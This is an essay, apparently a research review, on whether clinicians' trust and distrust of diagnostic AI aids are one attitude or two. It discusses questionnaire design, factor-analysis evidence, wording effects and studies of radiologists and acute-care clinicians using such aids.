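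According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in JAMA goes further, claiming that where AI is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats humans and AI working together. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) raises the same worry, that a supervising physician may sometimes make the result less accurate. In terms of the example, physicians would reject more right answers than wrong ones. Some comparisons in this debate come from simulated examinations, which are weaker evidence about ordinary care.

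Accuracy also varies between groups of patients. In a JAMA editorial covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Khera and colleagues point out that deferring to a model may benefit patients in settings where it performs well and harm them where it does not. To apply the framework, a hospital would therefore need accuracy figures for each kind of case. It would also need cases that its clinicians and the aid had judged separately, to learn how far their errors overlapped.

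### Whether software can be trusted at all

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, which gives a philosophical reason for dropping the word "trust". He illustrates the difference with two examples. A thief who has noticed that a homeowner is out from nine to seven every Monday relies on her to be out again while he burgles her house, but he does not trust her. A man who has been in pain for years both relies on and trusts his doctor of 15 years when he goes to her, confident that she will help.

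Hatherley draws on the philosophy of trust for two explanations of why patients can trust a doctor but not an AI. The first is that a patient expects his doctor to act out of goodwill, or because she has taken his interests as her own, and software has no motives. Hatherley quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin: "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". The second is that a doctor who accepts a patient's trust takes on a duty, and people can blame her if she fails in it. If an AI misses a fatal illness, they will blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley compares trusting an AI to trusting the sun to rise, where people rely on something that has no duty to them.

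Hatherley is right that trust and reliance are different relationships, but his argument is a weaker objection to research on clinicians' attitudes than it first seems. A radiologist can trust software in Lee and See's sense without believing it has goodwill. Hatherley would call this attitude confidence in the software's reliability, but she would still have it, and it could still affect her decisions.

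His argument may better support the single scale. Since software has no ill will either, a clinician can distrust only its performance. Goodwill and ill will towards a person can plausibly coexist, but expecting software to be accurate and expecting it to be wrong look much more like two ends of one scale. The exception is where benefit and harm can both rise, as with the aid that both corrects and misleads clinicians more often.

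Hatherley worries mainly about patients, who can go on trusting their doctors while doctors treat AI as another instrument, like a stethoscope. If AI becomes more accurate than doctors and doctors have to defer to it, patients will depend on something they cannot trust. He deliberately leaves aside trust in institutions, so his argument does not rule out a radiologist trusting or distrusting the company that built the aid.

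### Why a clinician rejected the advice

The standard objection to studying reliance alone is that it does not show why a clinician rejected a mark. Suppose a radiologist dismisses a correct mark on a lung scan. She may have expected the aid to mislead her because it had been marking blood vessels as nodules all week. She may have had no view of the aid, looked carefully at the spot and mistaken it for a scar. Or, like many of the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues watched, she may have had no way to investigate a surprising result. All three decisions count as under-reliance, but evidence of the aid's accuracy might change the first, while the second calls for practice in reading scans.

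Researchers who study only behaviour can answer that experiments are better than questionnaires at finding causes. They could show some radiologists the aid's record, give others more time, and see whose decisions improve. This is a good answer, but they would first have to decide which remedies were worth testing, and asking clinicians what they expect of the aid is an easy way to find out.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticize both kinds of measure in *Over-Relying on Reliance*. They group trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task under the name "trap", and argue that evaluations often fail to capture when AI is and isn't useful to clinicians. For instance, a radiologist might reject a mark but still benefit from it if it made her look again and notice something nearby.

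Reasons also matter in individual disagreements between clinicians and AI. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* finds shortcomings in all three usual rules (defer to the AI, overrule it, or seek a second human opinion) and proposes distinguishing between types of disagreement instead. A record of which clinicians accepted which AI recommendations would not be enough to distinguish those types.

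The three positions differ on questions that researchers can test:

1. Do scores for trust and distrust still come apart once researchers allow for the wording of the items? The two-dimensional view needs them to. On the one-dimensional view, any remaining difference should be small and useless for prediction.
2. When clinicians use the same aid for the same task, do those who score high on both scales behave differently from those who score low on both? If they do not, the torn clinician is a poor argument for a second scale.
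3. Do clinicians with more trust accept more wrong advice in particular, or simply more advice? If their trust predicts neither, there is a stronger case for studying reliance alone.
4. Among clinicians with equal trust, do the more distrustful ones accept less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice? Peters and Visser's case for healthy distrust depends on this. On a single scale, clinicians with equal trust should not differ in distrust at all.
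5. When training helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong, do changes in their attitudes help to explain who improves? Someone who would study reliance alone expects that hospitals could choose the same training without ever asking about attitudes.

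## Whether questionnaires detect two constructs or two ways of wording items

Researchers who look for separate trust and distrust scores in answers about automation mostly use the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust: the system is deceptive; it behaves in an underhanded manner; I am suspicious of its intent, action or outputs; I am wary of it; and its actions will have a harmful outcome. The other seven express trust: I am confident in the system; it provides security; it has integrity; it is dependable; it is reliable; I can trust it; and I am familiar with it. Scharowski and colleagues report that studies of AI use this scale far more often than any other trust questionnaire.

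### From words to statements

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) describe how they built their scale. Earlier questionnaires were based on the assumption that trust and distrust were opposites, which the researchers wanted to test. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics helped them collect 96 words related to trust or distrust, such as "honesty", "reliability" and "betray". Then 120 people rated the words, some for how positively or negatively each word was related to trust and others for how it was related to distrust.

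Words rated as more closely related to trust were rated as more negatively related to distrust. The correlation between the average trust and distrust ratings was −0.96 for trust in general, and −0.95 for both trust between people and trust in machines. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust lie on a single dimension, so a separate scale for distrust was unnecessary.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the correlation is across words, not across people with attitudes to a system. If one group rated how closely words were related to love and another rated the same words for hate, "tender" would score high for love and low for hate. Those ratings would show that love and hate are opposite in meaning, but they wouldn't rule out a son both loving and hating his father.

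In the last step, 30 people judged how similar 30 of the words were, two at a time. Jian and colleagues sorted the words into 12 groups and wrote a statement for each. They did not ask anyone to rate a real system with the statements, and they called the result a proposed scale that still needed validation. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's online database of scales also criticise this lack of validation, and add that the word groups behind the statements seem to match those for trust between people rather than trust in machines. That might explain why the scale has an item about underhanded behaviour, which is hard to apply to software that marks nodules.

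### One score or two

On the one-dimensional reading, a researcher reverses the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a 5 becomes a 3, and then averages all 12. On the two-dimensional reading, she averages the seven trust answers and the five distrust answers separately. Researchers do both, but only separate scores distinguish these two radiologists, one torn about an aid and the other indifferent to it:

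| | Trust answers | Distrust answers | Trust score | Distrust score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn radiologist | 6 on all seven | 5 on all five | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Indifferent radiologist | 3 on six, 4 on one | 1 on all five | 3.14 | 1.00 | 4.75 |

The torn radiologist's trust answers add up to 42 and her reversed distrust answers to 15. The indifferent radiologist's add up to 22 and 35. Both total 57, so each radiologist has a mean score of 4.75 across the 12 items.

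The example shows only that the combined score would lose information if clinicians answered like this and meant it. A defender of the single scale could reply that few clinicians answer this way, or that those who do have misread the distrust items.

### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis, the method Dimoka used, starts from the correlations between all pairs of items and looks for a few underlying factors that could have produced them. Suppose a single attitude lies behind all 12 answers and each item has a loading of 0.8 on it. After reversal, every pair of items should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, including a trust item paired with a distrust item. If there are instead two attitudes that correlate at 0.5 after reversal, two items from the same set will still correlate at 0.64, but a trust item and a distrust item will correlate at only 0.32.

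In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army experiments in which people and an autonomous agent searched for targets in a simulation. The positive items "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90, and the negative items "deceptive" and "underhanded" at 0.76, but "dependable" and "deceptive" correlated at only 0.50 after "deceptive" was reverse-scored.

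In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher estimates the number of factors from the data. In a confirmatory one, she specifies the factors in advance and checks how well they reproduce the correlations between items. Two common measures of fit are the RMSEA and the CFI, which are 0 and 1 respectively for a perfect fit. Either analysis can show that the distrust items form a separate group, but not why.

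### Two factors, again and again

Spain, Bustamante and Bliss made the first attempt to validate the scale in 2008. According to Wright and colleagues, 60 students monitored a display with the help of an automated aid and filled in the scale after each of three trials. A model with two correlated factors fitted their answers better than a model with one factor or two uncorrelated factors. Wright and colleagues also found two factors, which correlated at 0.56 after reverse-scoring, or at 0.69 when they counted only one questionnaire per person.

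Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test, with 1,485 American adults. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated vehicle, one working well and the other failing, and rated the AI after each. The failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, and the failing vehicle approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. A single factor fitted the answers poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.157 and a CFI of 0.887. Two factors fitted better, with an RMSEA of 0.103 and a CFI of 0.952. That CFI just met the researchers' criterion of 0.95, but the RMSEA was well above their limit of 0.06, so two factors do not fully describe the answers either.

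Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, or about −0.77 after the standard correction for measurement error. At the corrected value, trust accounts for about 59% of the variation in distrust, so on these figures a distrust score adds substantial information beyond a trust score.

The correlation of −0.70 also combines differences between the videos with differences among people who watched the same video. People who watched a good system reported more trust and less distrust than people who watched a failing one, and this alone would produce a strong negative correlation even if the two attitudes were unrelated within each video. The correlation within each video is more relevant to clinicians who all use the same aid. Estimated from the published means and standard deviations for the four videos, it averages about −0.46, or roughly −0.55 after correcting for noise. On the corrected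 figure, trust would account for only about 30% of the variation in distrust among people judging the same system.

The same means are also evidence for the single scale. The good chatbot scored 2.57 points higher than the failing one on trust and 2.50 points lower on distrust. For the vehicle, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. The quality of the AI, the one cause that Scharowski and colleagues manipulated, moved both scores by almost exactly the same amount in opposite directions, although advocates of two dimensions hold that trust and distrust have different causes.

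They did find a difference in emotions, as Luhmann's contrast between calm trust and heated distrust would predict. Positive feelings while watching correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust. Negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were just the reverse of trust, the two correlations in each pair should have been the same size.

### Two factors but one score

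McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but used one combined score. In their first study, 270 American adults read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had performed well or badly. The item about being wary did not clearly belong to either factor there, but it fitted better with the distrust items in the next study.

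The combined score predicted what people said they would do. Among those who read about the medical app, the version of the story they read, their age, gender, education and general readiness to trust people and machines together accounted for 64% of the variation in their intention to use it. Adding the combined score raised this to 88%. But intending to follow an imaginary app is very different from making a clinical decision, and some of the intention items, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", are close in meaning to the trust items.

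McGrath and colleagues justified a single score partly by the scale's high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha is high when the items correlate well on average, which can happen even when a scale measures two things. In the example above, where the two attitudes correlate at only 0.5, alpha for all 12 items would still be about 0.91.

McGrath and colleagues' better evidence for a single score comes from a three-item version of the scale: I am confident in the AI assistant, it is reliable, and I can trust it. In two further studies, some people answered these three items and others answered all 12. Statistical models that included the short score accounted for 85% and 88% of the variation in intention to use the system, against 80% and 76% for models with the full score. Leaving out every distrust item therefore doesn't seem to have weakened the predictions. But McGrath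 and colleagues, like Benamati and colleagues in online banking, measured only intentions to use the system, and distrust may have more effect on whether people check it.

### How wording can create a second factor

All five distrust items on the scale are unfavourable to the system, and all seven trust items are favourable, so a factor that separates distrust from trust also separates unfavourable from favourable wording. Scharowski and Perrig set out this objection in detail, citing work by Schmitt and Stuits which shows that a second factor can appear when as few as 10% of respondents answer carelessly.

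Careless answering can make one attitude look like two. Suppose again that there is only one attitude, and that every pair of items correlates at 0.64 once the distrust items are reverse-scored. Now suppose that 10% of people tick the same number for every item without reading, some choosing 2 and others 6, and that their answers have the same average and spread as everyone else's. Someone who ticks 6 throughout scores 6 on every trust item and, after reversal, 2 on every distrust item. Among these careless people, two items from the same set therefore correlate at 1, while a trust item and a distrust item correlate at −1. In the whole group, items from the same set correlate at 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 = 0.68, and items from different sets at 0.9 × 0.64 − 0.1 = 0.48. Factor analysis would find two factors that correlate at about 0.70, close to one of the figures from the Army experiments.

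Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because researchers have tried to remove it. Scharowski and colleagues included items that told people which answer to give, so that they could exclude anyone who got them wrong. Wright and colleagues excluded questionnaires with the same answer to all 12 items, and those in which at least three distrust answers matched at least four trust answers. They still found two factors. But the second rule can also exclude people who really do feel both trust and distrust. It would keep the torn radiologist in the table, who answered 6 and 5, but exclude her if she had answered 6 to everything and meant it.

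Careful respondents can also produce a second factor. Some habitually choose high or low numbers whatever the question, and people with no strong opinion may agree mildly with both kinds of item. Such habits could also explain the emotional differences in the video experiment, because people rated their feelings on a similar scale that ran up to "extremely". If positive feelings truly correlated at 0.29 with trust and −0.29 with distrust, and a shared habit of giving high ratings added 0.12 to both, the results would be the observed 0.41 and −0.17. For negative feelings, correlations of −0.39 and 0.39 with 0.07 added would become the observed −0.32 and 0.46. The emotional evidence is therefore open to the same objection as the factors, though this calculation does not prove that a habit caused the pattern.

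The content of the items is a further problem, because three of the five distrust items concern deception, underhandedness or suspicion of the system's intent. A radiologist whose aid keeps marking blood vessels as nodules may give it 2 for reliability and 1 for underhandedness, because she thinks it works badly but doesn't suspect it of bad intent. Many answers like hers would weaken the correlation between the two sets of items. The second factor would then be real, but it would separate doubts about competence from suspicions of bad intent, and a clinician can expect an aid to mislead her without suspecting its intent.

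Scharowski and Perrig note that the System Usability Scale, which asks how easy a product is to use, also splits into two factors, one for favourable items and one for unfavourable items. Lewis and Sauro recommended treating it as one scale anyway, because no theory of usability supports separating them. Scharowski and Perrig think trust is different because there is a theoretical case for two attitudes. That is a fair reason to keep investigating, but it weakens the factor analysis as evidence. If researchers need the theory to decide that the second factor is distrust and not wording, they cannot also use the factor to support the theory. Scharowski and colleagues concede that wording could explain their result and that the result should not be treated as final.

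In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) measured people's attitudes towards one piece of health advice with five trust items and five distrust items. One trust item is about feeling comfortable following the advice, and one distrust item is about feeling uncomfortable with following it. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis objected to this kind of wording when they accused researchers of merely reversing their trust items. Among 382 British adults, the two factors correlated at −0.84, yet a two-factor model still fitted significantly better than a one-factor model. If items about feeling "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" can load on different factors, a better fit for two factors is weak evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

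Kopka and colleagues also checked whether people followed the advice. Among 146 people whose first decision had differed from the advice, those with higher trust scores were more likely to switch (a correlation of 0.35), and those with higher distrust scores were less likely to (−0.19). Trust alone accounts for about 12% of the variation in switching. Adding distrust brings this to about 14%, if the two scores were as closely related in this group as in the whole sample. A gain this small could be chance. People also filled in the questionnaire after deciding, so their answers may partly reflect what they had just done.

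### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

One remedy is to write trust and distrust items in both favourable and unfavourable words. A questionnaire for clinicians might include these four, among others:

| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (trust) | The aid helps me reach the right diagnosis. | The aid is no help in reaching a diagnosis. |
| Harm (distrust) | My patients are safe when I follow the aid. | The aid could lead me to harm a patient. |

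If trust and distrust are separate, the two items about harm should load on the same factor, and so should the two about benefit. If the second factor comes from wording, the favourable items should load together instead, whatever they are about. Such items are hard to write because many clinicians would take "my patients are safe when I follow the aid" as a plain statement of trust. If no item could describe low distrust without seeming to describe trust, that would itself count against having two scales.

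Researchers could also include wording in the statistical model by assuming one attitude behind all the items and adding a second factor for a tendency to answer unfavourable items in a particular way. On the existing scale, this cannot distinguish distrust from a wording effect, because the unfavourable items are exactly the distrust items. A model with a wording factor for those five will always fit at least as well as one with a distrust factor. The comparison becomes informative with mixed items like those in the table, or if the same people also answer favourable and unfavourable items about something unrelated, such as their commute, where a habit of agreeing with everything should also appear.

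The most convincing evidence for two constructs would be a cause that changes one score and not the other. Random assignment should spread careless respondents and those who favour high numbers about evenly across groups, so they are unlikely to produce a difference between groups. Wright and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that comes close to this test. Twenty people worked with four versions of an agent that differed in how openly it reasoned and learned. One version filled gaps in its reasoning itself, and another required the person to fill them. Average trust was 5.16 with the first and 4.50 with the second, while average distrust was 2.14 and 2.55. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the difference in trust came close.

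A sample of 20 people is too small to show that trust changed and distrust did not. Wright and colleagues also report that the version of the agent affected the two scores differently, and they treat this as support for separating them. But they did not reverse the distrust scores for this comparison, so trust would go down as distrust went up even if both scores measured a single construct.

A sharper experiment could assign each radiologist to one of the two imaginary aids, which have the same net gain even though one both corrects and misleads radiologists more often. If radiologists gave that aid higher scores for both trust and distrust, neither a single scale nor the wording of the items could easily explain the result. If they gave both aids about the same scores, or if distrust rose only as much as trust fell, the second scale would look unnecessary.

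### From volunteers to clinicians

None of these researchers set out to recruit clinicians. They studied students, people in military simulations and adults from online panels, and Scharowski and colleagues list medical diagnosis among the settings where the scale still needs testing. Clinicians might well answer differently. A radiologist can often check the aid's mark against the image, whereas someone watching a video of a car has nothing to check. She also works with the same aid for months, which matters for the item about familiarity with the system. That item was only weakly related to the others in Spain and colleagues' analysis (a loading of 0.34). If her answer to it rises from 1 to 7 and her other answers stay the same, her combined score rises by half a point and her trust score by almost a full point, even though she doesn't trust the aid any more.

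Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found evidence in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings, so a score above the midpoint of 4 does not necessarily mean that a clinician leans towards trust. Comparing clinicians who fill in the same version is safer than stating how much any one of them trusts the aid.

Until someone runs the decisive tests, it makes sense to report trust and distrust separately, as Scharowski and colleagues advise. Researchers can combine the two scores later but cannot recover them from a combined score. Testing the two factors among clinicians will take a large sample. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20 responses for each quantity that a model has to estimate. The two-factor model has 25 such quantities (12 loadings, 12 amounts of noise and one correlation), so by that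 rule it needs 500 clinicians, more than twice the number of dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study. When a study is too small to check the scale, Scharowski and colleagues recommend sharing the answers so that others can pool them.

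## Sorting clinicians by their levels of trust and distrust

A hospital that scored trust and distrust separately could place each of its radiologists in one of the four combinations that Lewicki and colleagues described for business relationships. This sorting would be useful only if radiologists in different combinations treated the aid differently. The table shows the theory's predictions, most of which extend claims about people in general to radiologists.

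| | When the aid marks a spot | When the aid marks nothing | Source of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust, low distrust | She accepts the mark without checking it. | She stops searching early. | Lewicki and colleagues, who expect little felt need for protection; Luhmann, for whom trust takes bad outcomes out of consideration |
| High trust, high distrust | She checks the mark, then accepts or rejects it. | She finishes her own search. | Lewicki and colleagues, who expect people to pursue benefits while monitoring risks; Peters and Visser, who recommend this mixture for AI |
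| Low trust, high distrust | She rejects the mark or never opens the results. | She searches as if she had no aid. | Lewicki and colleagues, who expect fear and suspicion |
| Low trust, low distrust | She does whatever takes least effort. | She does whatever takes least effort. | An inference from Lewicki and colleagues, who describe a person with no particular expectations |

A single scale is enough to predict that a trusting radiologist will accept the aid's marks and a distrustful one will reject them. But it can give the same score to a torn radiologist (high in both trust and distrust) and an indifferent one (low in both). The case for a second scale therefore depends on whether these two radiologists behave differently.

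An indifferent clinician's actions depend on how the hospital has set up the software. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, showed 11 clinicians in Atlanta two mock alerts that recommended a different intravenous fluid for a patient with an infection. One had buttons for accepting or rejecting the change. In the other, the software had already changed the order, and the clinician had to cancel the change to keep the original fluid. A clinician who ignores the first alert leaves the original fluid in place, which is under-reliance if the advice was right. If she ignores the second, she gives the new fluid, which is over-reliance if the advice was wrong. Ten of the 11 preferred the alert with the buttons. The alerts concerned treatment, but a hospital makes a similar choice when it decides whether a diagnostic aid's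 marks appear on a scan automatically.

To tell the profiles apart, researchers would need to see both which marks a radiologist accepts and whether she enlarges the image around a mark or compares it with an older scan before deciding. Acceptance alone would not be enough, because trusting and torn radiologists should both accept most of the correct marks, as should indifferent ones where acceptance is the default.

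Sorting clinicians also requires a cutoff for high scores. A common method is to split each score at its median, so that half the clinicians are high on trust and half are high on distrust. The share who are torn, meaning high on both, then depends on the correlation between the scores. If both scores follow bell curves, that share is a quarter when the scores are unrelated. It falls to about 17% at a correlation of −0.46, the estimate for people who watched the same video in Scharowski and colleagues' study, and to about 9% at −0.84, the figure from Kopka and colleagues' health advice questionnaire. Some of these clinicians would be torn only by comparison with their colleagues, because where most people score 2 out of 7 for distrust, a 3 counts as high.

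### Trusting the software, its maker, its marks or its silence

A clinician can fit different profiles depending on what they are asked about. *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 staff at Norwegian laboratories that test patients' nerve, muscle and brain function. Of these, 78% trusted public healthcare providers to store and use health data responsibly when training AI, but only 8% trusted commercial suppliers to do so. The question was about handling data, so staff who distrusted the suppliers may still have thought their software accurate. A single scale from distrust to trust would capture this difference if staff rated the company and its product separately.

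Opinions of the maker can still affect opinions of the product. About half of the Norwegian staff said they would trust a system more if it came from Norway or elsewhere in Europe, and 9% said so of systems from other parts of the world. Staff also wrote that working with poorly performing AI had lowered their trust in AI decision support more broadly, presumably including tools that had never failed them.

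Even when the question is only about the software, a clinician can respond to it in two ways. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while the system is silent. Because "reliance" has a wider meaning in most work on diagnostic aids, the clearer terms here are acting on the aid's marks and taking no precautions when there are no marks, and a radiologist may do either without the other.

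How much a radiologist should act on an aid's marks depends on how often marked images contain disease, while how much she should rely on the absence of a mark depends on how often unmarked images are healthy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 mammograms show cancer, and the aid marks 9 of those 10 but also 700 of the 990 healthy ones. Of the 709 marked mammograms, 9 show cancer, or 1.3%, which is barely above the 1% she would have expected without the aid. Of the 291 unmarked ones, only 1 shows cancer, or 0.3%. She would be right to give the marks little weight and to find their absence more reassuring, although she would miss that one cancer if she stopped searching unmarked mammograms altogether. She could not express this difference by rating the single item "I can trust the system."

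Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, provide a real example of the danger of relying on software when it flags nothing. Twenty film readers in British breast screening judged 60 sets of mammograms with the help of software that marks suspicious areas with prompts. Thirty of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers had chosen cases so that the software missed 20 of these cancers, either by placing no prompt or by prompting the wrong area. On average, readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers gave the same mammograms without prompts to 19 other readers, who found significantly more of the cancers. The gap was widest for the cancers that the software had failed to prompt.

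The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. However, the group with prompts included more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19), so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain its worse results. All 20 had also used the software in an earlier trial, in which it missed at most about a third of the cancers, and the researchers had tried to disguise the change. The readers may have learned to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer when it was safer to do so.

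Other readers seem to have been less affected. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, film readers recalled 82% of the cancers that the software had prompted correctly, as well as 29 cancers that it had not prompted. The researchers concluded that missing prompts had not misled the readers. The 29 cancers alone would not justify this conclusion, because readers might have found more of the unprompted cancers without the software. A comparison with unaided readers, like the one Alberdi and colleagues made, could settle the point.

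*Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) analysed data from a large system that reminded doctors about preventive care for patients with heart disease. The doctors acted on the reminders, but there was no evidence that they relied on the absence of a reminder as a sign that no care was needed. Mammography readers seem to have become less vigilant when the software marked nothing, whereas these doctors, who presumably knew which patients needed attention, carried on as before. In laboratory tasks, acting on alarms and relying on their absence are only partly independent. Dixon and Wickens (2006) found that false alarms made people less willing to do either, while missed events affected only their willingness to rely on the absence of an alarm.

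*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) described responses to warnings and to their absence as possible "dimensions of users' trust in warning systems". This idea is easily confused with the view that trust and distrust are separate dimensions. Meyer's distinction is between an aid's marks and its silence, and a radiologist could in principle both trust and distrust each, so it does not show that trust and distrust are separate. But researchers who ignore it could misclassify a radiologist who is wary of marks and comfortable with silence as ambivalent, when she has one clear attitude to each.

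### What clinicians say raises trust and distrust

If trust and distrust have different causes, clinicians should give different reasons for them. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, 16 of them qualitative, and found eight themes: transparency, training and familiarity, usability, clinical reliability, validation in different settings, ethical and legal questions, human-centred design, and customisation and control. The review lists transparency, usability and reliability as aids to trust, and opaque algorithms, poor training and ethical problems as barriers to it.

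The barriers do not necessarily cause distrust. Poor training, for example, may only leave a nurse indifferent to an aid. Opacity is the lack of transparency, so the two lists include the same factor in opposite forms. Tun and colleagues reviewed what affects trust, so their review can hardly show whether distrust has causes of its own.

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals at eight institutions. The interviewees' trust depended on whether the system had been validated on local patients, whether their institution endorsed it, how transparent it was and who would be accountable for mistakes. Their worries included errors presented with confidence, biased algorithms and breaches of confidentiality. A hospital's endorsement is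 a plausible reason to expect good from an aid, and an error presented with confidence is a reason to expect harm, so at least these two look like separate causes of trust and distrust. But some of the interviewees had never used such software and were describing what they imagined.

The clinicians in Atlanta gave both kinds of reasons. They wanted an explanation of each recommendation, with links to the evidence, and the power to overrule it. Several expected the data to cause harm. An emergency physician complained that recorded vital signs contain a lot of "garbage", a nurse said that a model built on garbage would harm people, and an intensive care physician feared harm to groups of patients about whom there was little data. Better explanations would probably not relieve that last fear, and might even confirm that the model had learned from too few patients like the one being treated.

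Other complaints were about extra work rather than harm. One nurse said that people would avoid a tool that made them click more. If she ignored the aid for that reason, a hospital might wrongly conclude that she distrusted it and show her accuracy figures instead of reducing the number of clicks.

The interviews suggest that usability and endorsement mainly affect how much clinicians expect an aid to help, and that bad data and bias mainly affect how much they expect it to do harm. Reliability and transparency probably affect both expectations in opposite directions, as they would if trust and distrust were two ends of a single scale. To test this division, interviewers would have to ask each clinician one question about what makes her expect the aid to help her and another about what makes her expect it to mislead her.

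### The acute-care survey and its single rating

In early 2025, Darla and colleagues also surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, the Atlanta hospital group where they did the interviews. Most worked in intensive care (39) or emergency medicine (13). The clinicians gave one five-point rating of their trust in AI recommendations for each of four kinds of patient.

| Patient | Somewhat or strongly trust AI | Strongly distrust AI |
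|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% | 2% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% | 7% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% | 12% |
| In the emergency department, without a clear diagnosis | 44% | not given |

The fall in trust after the stable patients is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The rise in strong distrust is less certain because it was from only one person (2%) to seven (12%) out of 57. An exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03 if that one person was also among the seven, and about 0.07 if not.

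The survey could not have detected trust and distrust in the same clinician, because each respondent gave one answer per patient on a single scale from distrust to trust. Two clinicians might both choose "somewhat trust" for stable patients and the midpoint for the critically ill. One expects less help from the software when a patient is very sick. The other expects just as much help, but fears its mistakes more because such a patient is less likely to survive them. The survey would record the first clinician's loss of trust and the second's added distrust as the same change in answers.

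There is slight evidence that the second kind of clinician exists. Five of the interviewed clinicians also discussed a man with septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were sceptical about using AI for routine steps, such as giving the first fluids, but more open to it for complicated decisions, such as choosing a drug to raise his blood pressure, provided they could trust the data. These five found the software more useful for harder decisions, whereas clinicians in the survey trusted it less when patients were sicker. Both could be true if expected benefit and expected harm rise together. Five people are far too few to establish this, and Darla and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration.

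Other answers in the survey show that favourable and worried views often coexist. Of the 57 respondents, 43 agreed that AI insights complement their expertise and 45 agreed that over-reliance on AI poses risks to patients, so at least 31, more than half, must have agreed with both. This is weak evidence that the same person both trusts and distrusts an aid, because a clinician can worry that her colleagues will rely on it too much without expecting it to mislead her.

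One emergency physician in the interviews described his or her approach as "trust, but verify", and said that a system has to make logical sense and have robust data behind it before he or she would trust it. A single scale can represent this approach, because the physician decides whether to trust a system after examining it, although the quoted phrase sounds like the torn profile. A nurse who trusted AI "50%" and still went through the reasoning herself could be torn, or could be at the midpoint of a single scale.

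### Measuring the good and the bad separately

Maier, Jussupow and Heinzl (2019), in *Good, Bad, or Both?*, used a method that can detect mixed attitudes. They asked 54 advanced medical students and 20 physicians about a diagnostic and treatment system modelled on IBM's Watson for Oncology. Participants first had to consider only its advantages, ignore its disadvantages and rate how good the advantages were from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Then they did the reverse. They answered similar pairs of questions about their feelings and their overall opinion. The average of the three positive ratings is P and the average of the three negative ratings is N. Ambivalence is then

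(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first part is the average strength of the two sides, and the second subtracts the difference between them. Suppose a physician gives three positive ratings of 4, 4 and 3, and three negative ratings of 3. Then P is 3.67 and N is 3, so her ambivalence is 3.33 − 0.67 = 2.67. The average ambivalence in the study was 1.91.

Extreme ratings show what the formula adds to a simple balance of good against bad, and what it leaves out.

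| | P | N | Balance (P − N) | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 4 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Torn | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Opposed | 1 | 4 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The balance alone cannot distinguish torn physicians from indifferent ones, and the ambivalence score alone cannot distinguish enthusiasts from opponents. Using both distinguishes all four groups, but so does using the original P and N, which are easier to interpret.

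The study also contains unusually direct evidence of mixed views about a single effect of the system. Maier and colleagues asked whether particular effects would be positive, negative or both. For the number of medical errors, they counted 94 evaluations from 74 people, 65 positive and 29 negative, so at least 20 people must have chosen both. Presumably these people thought the system would prevent some errors and cause others, like the imaginary aid that both corrects and misleads a radiologist. The reply that mixed attitudes concern separate tasks has less force here, because both evaluations are about errors.

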